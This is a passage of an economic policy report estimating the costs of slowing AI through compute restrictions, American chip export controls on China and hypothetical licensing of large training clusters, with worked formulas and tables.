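Sytsma calls the results an upper bound on the economic gains. Agent World assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, that displaced workers find other uses for their time without disruption, and that electricity never runs short. It also assumes that agents can replace people in every job and are at least as productive. Current studies suggest that AI and workers complement each other, in which case the human workforce would still limit growth. Two other choices lower the estimate: the study stops in 2045 and keeps the difficulty of finding new ideas close to its historical level.

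The real world is also somewhere between the two worlds, since AI agents already do some work independently. In Tool World, there are no such agents for 20 years, so the 3.8-point gap doesn't measure the annual cost of a short delay.

### GATE: from chips to output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this chain in more detail. Investment buys chips, while research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Together these determine effective compute, which the economy divides between training and inference.

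Training determines which tasks AI can do. Automation begins to rise once the best model's effective training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. If full automation took 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the threshold.

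Inference determines how much of this work AI does. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one worker. These digital workers combine with people and capital to produce output, and some of that output pays for more chips.

Developers can also substitute inference compute for training compute, within limits. Using 10 to 100 times more inference compute on a task has about the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. Under a cap on training runs, AI could still do some tasks that would otherwise require a run above the cap, but each task would cost more to run.

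Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default version of the GATE model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Users can cap large training runs or tax hardware in the model. In a related experiment, Potlogea and Ho assume that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. These assumptions lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

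In a version of GATE that also prevents workers from moving to other tasks, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. This version includes no legal limit on AI, so it doesn't test the effect of one. It does suggest that less investment in compute mainly postpones the growth in GATE.

GATE's figures are much less reliable than its account of the mechanism. The default version predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 30 times the total capital spending that the five largest American investors plan for 2026. The model assumes AI can replace people in physical work but doesn't include the robots this would need. But it also leaves out any AI contribution to research outside computing, which would raise growth further.

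### The cost of a delay

These models describe what AI adds to output over time. The cost of a delay is the difference between that output path and one where AI's contribution comes later. Let N(t) be output in year t without AI, and m(t) the factor by which AI multiplies it.

1. Baseline output in year t is N(t) × m(t).
2. If AI arrives d years late, it contributes in year t what it would have contributed d years earlier. Output is N(t) × m(t − d).
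3. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap in each year. Discounting the gaps at a rate r and adding them up gives the loss:

Loss = Σ N(t) × [m(t) − m(t − d)] / (1 + r)^t

A limit on AI shifts only m, because it doesn't hold back population growth or ordinary investment. The delay d equals the slowdown multiplied by how long it lasts. The previous section estimated that halving the growth of compute slows AI progress by a quarter to a half, so halving it for two years delays AI by six months to a year. Output may fall behind by less if companies are still adopting older models.

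The table applies the formula to a one-year delay in a $32 trillion economy that grows 2% a year without AI, using a 5% discount rate.

| What AI adds to growth | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 20 years | Loss over 20 years, as a share of current annual GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year for ten years | 0.1% | none | 0.9% ($0.3 trillion) |
| 1 point a year for ten years | 1% | none | 9% ($2.9 trillion) |
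| 1 point a year for good | 1% | 1% | 16% ($5.2 trillion) |
| 2.6 points a year for good | 2.5% | 2.5% | 49% ($16 trillion) |

In the first two rows, AI's contribution to output has a ceiling. The delayed economy reaches it a year late, and the gap in output then closes. Ignoring discounting and ordinary growth, the total loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the final gain.

In the last two rows, AI keeps adding to growth, so the delayed economy stays a year behind. The bottom row uses RAND's median gap. Its loss of 49% is close to RAND's median at the same discount rate, which is 0.7 years of GDP, or about 0.5 after subtracting ordinary growth.

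The estimated loss depends heavily on the end date. Counting all future years raises the loss in the third row from 16% of GDP to 52%, and the loss in the last row from 49% to more than seven years of GDP. If the economy grew faster than the discount rate, the total would have no limit. If AI made growth accelerate, as in RAND's most extreme runs, the gap would widen every year.

A compute overhang reduces the loss. Suppose AI progress stops for a year and then runs at double speed because developers have accumulated chips and ideas. The economy catches up after one more year. If AI adds one percentage point to growth each year, the loss is about 1% of GDP, compared with 16% over 20 years if the economy stays a year behind.

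### Checking the formula against the trillion-dollar claim

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy calculates that raising American growth per person from 2% to 2.1% for a single year is worth roughly a trillion dollars. Krier (2026) cites this calculation in a comment on pausing AI development. An extra 0.1% of GDP per person is $90 a year, or $765 billion for 340 million Americans over 25 years. Clancy adds $479 billion for health, assuming that faster progress also lengthens each life by 1.8 days, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

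The formula gives a similar answer for income alone. At a 5% discount rate, output that stays 0.1% lower costs about $560 billion over 25 years and $1.1 trillion over all future years. Clancy's more detailed model, described in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), covers 300 years and gives $1.2 trillion.

Clancy's figure holds only if the lost progress is never recovered. Krier applies it to a pause in AI development, after which the economy might catch up. If it caught up within a year, the same 0.1% would cost about $32 billion.

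## How chip export restrictions cost money, and who pays

A country that restricts chip exports may lose sales, and the excluded country has less compute and makes slower AI progress. Both losses are smaller if someone else gets the chips or the use of them. American controls on sales to China are the main example, and the US government has tightened and loosened them often enough to provide some evidence on the effects of both.

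### The rules in December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, which dominates the market, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then relented. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. That chip is six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate in Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025).

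Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed each application for the H200 and similar chips instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American customers, and they can't reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, where they also incur a 25% tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

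An American licence has not guaranteed a sale. From December 2025 to May 2026, officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but did not explain why.

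Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy, for example in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries.

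The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the 16-bit precision common in training, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, less than 1% of the 10²⁰ FLOPS that some regulatory proposals set for clusters. At 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least five months.

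The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago, if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

A separate licence requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

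The remote-access rule may not survive in its present form. The Commerce Department's export bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the bureau has legal authority for the whole rule. The same rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide but never came into use.

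### When a denied chip costs the seller little

A refused sale costs the seller the difference between what it would have earned from the Chinese customer and what it earns from the chips instead. Nvidia (2025) reported a gross margin of about 73%, so production costs took up about 27% of its revenue. At that margin, a refused order worth $1 billion gives the following losses.

| What happens to the chips | Seller's loss |
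|---|---|
| Another customer buys them at the same price | None |
| Another customer buys them at a 5% discount | $50 million |
| Nobody else wants them, and the factory never makes them | about $730 million |
| Nobody else wants them, and the factory has already made them | $1 billion |

The H20 was close to the table's bottom row. Nvidia had built it only for China, and the April 2025 ban left no time to sell the stock. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Nvidia also lost $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next (Malay Mail's *‘America wins’ when China runs on Nvidia* (2025)). Adding these figures to the write-off would count some of the loss twice, because Nvidia had made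 some of the written-off chips for those sales. It later found one customer outside China for $650 million worth of the chips (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is ‘Clear Buying Opportunity’*).

The top two rows fit Nvidia's main products better. The company said in November 2025 that rented chips were sold out, and demand has grown since. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice the figure a year earlier. Licensed sales to China contributed $2.4 billion, or about 2% of that, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. Sales to China once made up as much as a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

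The remote-access rule puts much more at risk. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. It also reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for chips such as the new Vera Rubin. Kress had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but Nvidia has just doubled its revenue with very few direct sales to China, so her expectation is plausible for as long as the backlog lasts.

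This argument is less convincing for the H200. Under the January policy, Nvidia could export H200s only if doing so took no production capacity away from American customers. If Nvidia met that condition, stopping the exports gave those customers no extra capacity. Some of the chips could still go to buyers in other countries, but a customer waiting for a Vera Rubin may not want a chip from two generations earlier. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also lose value as newer chips reach the market.

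If another customer buys the chips, most of the cost moves from the seller to the excluded buyer, and AI progress speeds up slightly wherever the chips end up. If they end up in the United States, the restriction could raise American output. The American government gives up some revenue, since a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in as much as $600 million a quarter.

### What American suppliers have lost

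Few exporters have as many customers waiting as Nvidia. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American suppliers in every industry. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that the US government had put on its export control lists since 1997. They then used supply-relationship data to find the American companies that had been selling to those targets, and compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that had not.

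When the government added a customer to a list, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5% more than they otherwise would have. This cost the average affected supplier $857 million in market value and all of them together $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to similar companies, and banks tightened the terms of their loans. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

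The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the US government intended, but they also dropped other Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would pass the goods on to the listed ones, which could make the supplier liable. In the following three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

That is the opposite of Kress's prediction for Nvidia. The two probably differ because the study's data end at about the time the AI boom began, and most of the suppliers sold goods that were not in short supply. Its results are a better guide to what export restrictions cost in normal conditions, or to what Nvidia would face once supply catches up with demand.

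The $130 billion is a loss of market value, not an annual loss. A company's market value reflects all the profits that investors expect it to make in future. At a discount rate of 5% to 8%, a $130 billion loss of market value corresponds to $6.5 billion to $10.4 billion of lost profit a year, or 0.02% to 0.03% of American GDP.

### A ban on all chips

The largest estimate in the debate comes from *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The estimate starts from Chinese demand for semiconductors of every kind, which was $151 billion in 2024. American companies supplied 50.7% of that, or $77 billion. ITIF then assumes that these companies lose some or all of those sales and find no other customers.

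| Share of Chinese sales lost | American sales lost in the first year | Research spending lost | Jobs lost in the chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $77 billion | $14 billion | over 80,000 |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | over 40,000 |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | about 20,000 |
| 10% (bans on named companies) | $8 billion | $1 billion | over 8,000 |

The first row describes a policy that no government has adopted. It would ban memory chips for phones and sensors for cars as well as AI chips, while the actual controls cover only the most advanced processors and the means of making them. ITIF acknowledges this. Logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, account for only $26 billion of the $77 billion, and that figure includes many ordinary chips.

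Lost sales also overstate the loss of GDP, because GDP counts only value added, which is a company's sales minus what it pays other companies for inputs. When Nvidia sells a chip, part of the price goes to the factory in Taiwan that made it and doesn't count toward American GDP. If inputs make up half of the industry's sales, losing $77 billion of sales would reduce value added by about $38 billion, or 0.12% of American GDP. The eventual loss would be smaller because some of the engineers and equipment would move to other work.

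The same correction gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the remote-access rule. At Nvidia's gross margin of 73%, the $44 billion to $62 billion in the Jefferies forecast includes $32 billion to $45 billion of value added, or 0.10% to 0.14% of GDP a year. The United States would lose that much only if Nvidia sold none of the chips to other buyers.

### Research spending and scale

ITIF worries most about innovation. Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so lower sales leave less money to design the next one. American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024. ITIF assumes that this share stays constant, so it calculates the $14 billion loss as 17.7% of $77 billion.

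The model also predicts that five years after a full decoupling, American companies would have 38% of the world market instead of 48%, and their foreign competitors would have more revenue to spend on research.

The record so far doesn't show research spending falling. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, examined the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. It used the companies' conference calls with investors to identify which of them the controls had affected, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after.

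| Controls | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth in research spending, unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 restrictions on Huawei | about 30% | about 30% |
| October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | 68% | 27% |

After the 2019 restrictions, patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. CSIS found no managers who reported that the controls had reduced innovation, although managers have little reason to volunteer such news to investors.

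CSIS names demand for AI chips as a likely explanation for the rise in research spending. The companies affected by the controls in 2022 were the ones that sold these chips, and demand took off within months. Without the controls, their research spending might have risen by more than 68%. Still, the comparison shows that growth elsewhere can easily outweigh lost Chinese revenue, which ITIF's fixed formula rules out. The prediction of lower research spending would be more relevant if the AI boom ended, because Chinese customers would then matter more to the chip companies' budgets.

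### Retaliation over minerals

Chinese retaliation against chip controls can impose costs on companies that don't make AI chips. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's expanded chip controls. Manufacturers use these metals in semiconductors, fibre-optic cables and ammunition. According to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), the ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries.

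China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Exporters still need a Chinese licence, and sales to the American military remain illegal (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony (The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)). Buyers could replace the antimony much more easily than the gallium.

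Only part of China's mineral policy counts as a cost of chip restrictions. Its rare earth controls, which gave China more leverage in the 2025 trade war, followed Trump's tariffs. But the disputes over chips and tariffs have since merged. China's Commerce Ministry said the remote-access rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. The present cost is small because China has suspended its ban, but each new chip rule raises the chance that it will end the suspension.

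China has also restricted American chips itself. In 2023 it banned the memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to the country, according to ITIF.

### Enforcement

Enforcement costs the government very little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the bill that would have authorised controls on remote access. CBO's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* estimates that enforcement would require seven officials and cost a total of $9 million from 2025 to 2030. It also estimates that compliance and lost sales would together cost companies more than $206 million, the threshold above which CBO must alert Congress, but doesn't give a total.

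The November rule will probably cost companies more than CBO's minimum, because it reaches further along the supply chain. An exporter must find out who ultimately owns or controls the customers of every foreign data centre it supplies. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law treats the exporter as knowing about a violation. Chip factories need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight point out that designers in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so those without an existing approval face immediate disruption.

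Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia are also likely to lose business. They need licences for new chips, while their American competitors in the same countries don't. They may lose Chinese tenants, and some of their other customers could move to American cloud companies.

### How compute still reaches Chinese developers

A restriction imposes its full cost on the excluded country only if it keeps compute out. Chinese developers have had three ways around the American controls.

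**Rental** was legal and probably the largest. Jefferies' forecast of $44 billion to $62 billion a year gives a rough idea of its size, and is about five to six times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China last quarter. Some of that money comes from customers with no link to China, because the rule also covers other buyers in the five added countries. The rule still allows some renting. A Chinese company could use 700 chips at each of ten data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them, as long as the sites didn't share work. That would be enough for experiments and for running finished models, but not for a large training run.

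**Smuggling** is harder to measure. The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. American authorities opened a criminal investigation in 2025, and Nvidia has refused to sell to the company since June of that year. Washington later put it on a trade blacklist. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (NPR, 2026) reports that Megaspeed maintains its business is lawful. The $12 billion is an upper limit for this case, but even 25% of it would exceed the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold to China under licence last quarter.

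**Distillation** reduces the number of chips a developer needs. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it part of the benefit of experiments and training runs that somebody else paid for. Chip controls can't prevent this, because it requires only an account with the company that runs the stronger model, or with a reseller. The developer still needs chips to train its own model and serve users. It can also copy only abilities that another company has already released, so distillation helps it catch up faster but doesn't put it ahead.

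### What the controls cost China

The economic loss to China depends on how much compute the controls remove after leakage. For example, if the controls halved Chinese developers' compute but it still grew at the usual rate, the theory of Whitfill and colleagues implies that Chinese AI would be one doubling of compute, or about seven months, behind where it would otherwise be.

The previous section put the cost of a one-year delay at 9% of annual GDP if AI adds one percentage point to growth for ten years. A seven-month delay would therefore cost about 5%. In an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of China's, that is $1 trillion in total, spread over about a decade. If AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year, the loss is about $100 billion. If the controls left China with a quarter of the compute, both losses would double.

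These sums overstate the loss in two ways. Chinese businesses can raise productivity for years with existing models. Beijing has also refused chips that Washington was willing to sell, so China would have gone without those even under a looser American policy. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have given Chinese developers 800 times the computing power that a data centre may now rent to them without a licence. The effect of that shortage is not a result of American controls, unless the controls are why Beijing no longer wants to depend on American chips.

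### Did the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

Huang has made the best-known case that the controls backfired. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had forced Chinese companies to buy from domestic designers and pushed Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He also argues that American companies benefit when Chinese developers build their models on American chips. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but other evidence supports part of his argument.

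Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the control lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. For several years, they bought advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted those sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes significant progress in Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor since the first controls.

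However, market share is a poor measure of whether China has gained. If Washington stops Nvidia from shipping chips, Nvidia's share falls and Huawei's rises even if Huawei makes no extra chips. Chinese developers would then have less compute in total. The H200 still significantly outperformed Chinese chips when Trump approved it, although Nvidia had already moved on to a newer generation. Tom's Hardware reports that the freeze on Nvidia's sales disrupted Chinese plans for large AI models.

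Beijing has threatened countermeasures, which also suggests that it does not expect to benefit from the remote-access rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, considers it very important for China to prevent further controls.

Both effects are probably real, but a developer loses compute as soon as a shipment stops, while a domestic chip industry takes years to build. The controls therefore cost China most in the early years and less as Chinese factories improve. The cost to American companies can grow over time, because customers who have rebuilt their systems around Huawei's chips may not return when the rules change.

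ITIF's figures aren't enough to determine how large that later loss would be. Under full decoupling, Chinese chipmakers gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, and South Korean companies gain the most, $21 billion. But ITIF divides the lost sales according to each country's existing market share, so its estimate leaves out any factories China builds because of the controls.

It is also unclear how much of China's investment the controls caused. CSIS says American companies might have lost Chinese customers even without the controls, because Beijing was already building domestic supply chains for critical technologies.

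US officials hoped that selling China the H200, an older generation of chip, would slow its push for chip independence while keeping the best chips out of reach. By May 2026 Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China, because Beijing was protecting the market for domestic chips, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, far fewer than Washington had approved. Trump has since suggested that he might allow Blackwell sales too, but only after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), and Chinese buyers may need them less by then.

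## How licensing large clusters would cost money

A cluster licence would apply to a country's own developers, who can otherwise build whatever they can pay for. As of December 2026, no major government licensed domestic AI clusters as such, so most of the costs in this section are worked examples. The main real evidence comes from American controls on the release of finished models.

### The closest existing rules

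Singapore passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* describes two licences. Data centres with at least 3 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment need an energy efficiency licence. Those with at least 10 MW also need a security and resilience licence, which cloud companies need too if they earn at least S$100 million (US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres cross the 10 MW or revenue threshold, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. A bank's ordinary servers count towards the megawatt thresholds as AI chips do, and the licence conditions cover break-ins, power cuts and energy use, not the models that customers train.

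South Korea has considered a similar measure, a January 2026 bill that would require an operating licence for AI data centres. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the bill as still under deliberation.

The United States requires export licences for some overseas data centres, but not for domestic ones. Large American data centres need many other permits, for example for air pollution, waste water and zoning (Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers*). A 2025 executive order is meant to speed up federal permits for projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of electricity demand. Bills in Congress would impose duties on data centres according to their size, without requiring them to get permission. One, which the Senate has passed, would make data centres above 20 MW pay more of the cost of expanding the grid (TechRadar's *US AI data centers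 over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*).

### How a licence would work

A full licensing system would have roughly six steps.

1. **Registration.** Chip factories, large buyers and data centres tell the regulator what they make or own. Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI, would also require permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.
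2. **Threshold.** The developer checks whether its planned cluster or training run is large enough to need a licence. The rule must also define when two sites count as one. The American export rule of November 2026 adds up the computing power of linked sites that share work (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).
3. **Application.** The developer describes the cluster's size, location, owners, purpose and security. The regulator can ask less of smaller projects. A draft American export rule reported by Capacity would give a simpler review to purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.
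4. **Conditions.** The regulator might require protection against cyberattacks, public reports on the size of training runs, or a way to halt the chips remotely. Plan A includes all three.
5. **Inspection.** Officials visit the site and compare its records with what the developer promised.
6. **Decision.** The regulator approves the cluster, approves a smaller one or refuses. Inspections continue after approval.

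Licensing a large cluster costs the developer money because it takes staff time and causes delay. If the regulator limits the cluster's size, the developer also loses some of the benefits of scale. Customers may pay more if only the largest companies can comply.

### Paperwork and monitoring

Nobody has measured the compliance cost of a cluster licence, because no developer has had to get one. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent" and compares them with American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. A licensed product can therefore be cheap, but the $14 price doesn't show how much licensing adds to it. The drug rules also cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, which don't appear in the price.

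As a rough estimate, if the owner of a $10 billion cluster employed 100 people full-time on compliance, at $300,000 each, that would cost $30 million a year, or 0.3% of the cluster's price. The government's costs would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office expected controls on remote access to chips to need only seven officials. Even if inspecting clusters took 200 officials, at $250,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year.

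### The cost of waiting

A short delay can easily cost more than the paperwork. Suppose a developer has finished its $10 billion cluster but can't switch it on until the regulator approves. Depreciation and the cost of capital together take 35% of the cluster's value a year. Thirty idle days cost:

$10 billion × 35% × 30/365 = about $290 million

This is 2.9% of the cluster's price, or $9.6 million a day. Three days of waiting cost almost as much as employing the 100 compliance staff for a year.

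The assumed 35% is reasonable for chips. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30% a year, which leaves 5% for the cost of capital. Buildings and power equipment lose value more slowly, but an idle cluster also loses its owner some profit when customers are waiting for capacity.

If the licence covers a particular training run, the developer can often use the cluster for other work while waiting for approval, such as running small experiments or serving customers with older models. The loss is then only the difference in value between that work and the planned training run.

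| Length of wait | Cluster sits idle | Other work worth 50% as much | Other work worth 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $290 million | $140 million | $58 million |
| 90 days | $860 million | $430 million | $170 million |
| 180 days | $1.7 billion | $860 million | $350 million |

The timing of the review matters as much as its length. A developer that applies before construction can wait for the licence while it builds or waits for other permits. For example, a six-month licence review adds no delay if the developer applies on the same day for an air permit that takes a year. A refusal before construction costs the developer its planning work and expected profit, and a refusal afterwards would also force it to sell the chips or divide them among smaller clusters.

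Singapore has removed most of the cost of waiting for a licence for existing data centres. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* explains that operators have six months to apply and can keep running until the regulator decides. The deadline applies only to the application, which addresses the industry's worry that six months was too short to meet the new requirements.

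These sums cover only the owner's loss, but the wider economy also loses if AI progress slows. If every frontier model arrives 30 days late but developers keep working on the next one, AI progress falls 30 days behind and stays there. Under the formula in section three, a one-year delay would cost $5.2 trillion over 20 years if AI permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth, so a one-month delay would cost about $430 billion. If AI adds only 0.1 points to annual growth for ten years, a one-month delay would cost about $25 billion.

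The delays would add up if developers had to wait for one approval before starting the next model. If each approval took a month, a developer that normally takes four months per model would take five, so its progress would slow by a fifth.

### When the regulator caps the size

A developer limited to clusters of 50,000 chips, as in section one's example, can still buy 100,000 and build two clusters. Each training run then takes six months instead of three, so the developer gets two models after six months, instead of one after three months and another after six.

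Linking the two clusters would avoid the delay if the rule allowed it. But Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. A company with fast private connections between its data centres could probably reach a much larger scale, which is a reason for a regulator to count linked sites as one cluster.

The cost rises as developers try to train larger models. By the estimate in section two, a cap that stopped training compute from growing would slow AI progress by up to half, so two years under it would delay AI by as much as a year. If AI adds one percentage point to growth for ten years, a year's delay would cost about $2.9 trillion. Even if AI adds only 0.1 points, the delay would cost about $300 billion. By comparison, if all of the roughly $840 billion that Americans spend each year on data centres and their equipment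 went into clusters that sat idle for 30 days, the owners would lose $24 billion a year, or $48 billion over two years.

### What a permit is worth

A cap on the total number of chips in large clusters would make permits valuable. Suppose developers want to run 1.5 million chips in such clusters, but the government allows only 1 million. Each chip costs $40,000, and its owner must earn 35% of that, or $14,000, a year to break even. Under the cap, developers bid up the rent for a chip to $20,000 a year. A permit is then worth the difference, $6,000 per chip per year.

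All the permits together are worth $6 billion a year, but this money only changes hands and is not lost output. Output falls because nobody can use the other 500,000 chips in a large cluster. Each of those chips would have earned between zero and almost $6,000 more than it cost, or $3,000 on average, so the loss is $1.5 billion a year. The loss is smaller if the chips do useful work in small clusters, and larger if the missing training runs would have helped later developers too.

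The government can collect the $6 billion by auctioning the permits and use it to cut other taxes. If it gives the permits away, the companies that receive them keep the money. AI users pay about the same either way, because the shortage of chips sets the price.

Singapore already rations data-centre capacity because it is short of land, power and water. The Straits Times reports that it awarded 200 MW to four operators in August 2026. Operators may face action if they fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised, so the government receives some of the capacity's value as investment and jobs.

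### Weaker competition

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more. A $10 million application would add 0.1% to the cost of a $10 billion cluster, but 2% to the cost of a $500 million one. Small companies also find it harder to pay for a cluster that isn't earning anything yet. Companies below a high licensing threshold avoid these costs until they try to catch up with the leaders. Large companies may therefore support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford.

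The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have tested the cost of licensing large clusters abroad, but it never came into use. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the rule's quotas on computing power for most countries and its system of approved data-centre operators. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to damage the business of many smaller companies that rent out data-centre space in countries with quotas.

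Higher prices alone would probably cost the economy little. Suppose weaker competition raises the price of $100 billion worth of AI services by 5%, and customers buy 5% less. They pay nearly $5 billion more for what they still buy, but most of this becomes extra profit for the sellers. The economy loses only about $125 million, which is the value of the purchases customers give up minus the cost of providing them. The loss would be much larger if licensing kept out competitors who would have found better methods.

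### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines how many projects bear these costs. The table compares three existing or proposed limits, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $40,000 and that each chip and its share of the server need 1.4 kilowatts.

| Threshold | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The November export rule's limit, applied to domestic clusters | about 750 | $30 million |
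| Singapore's 10 MW | about 7,000 | $280 million |
| 10²⁰ FLOPS, from regulatory proposals | about 100,000 | $4 billion |

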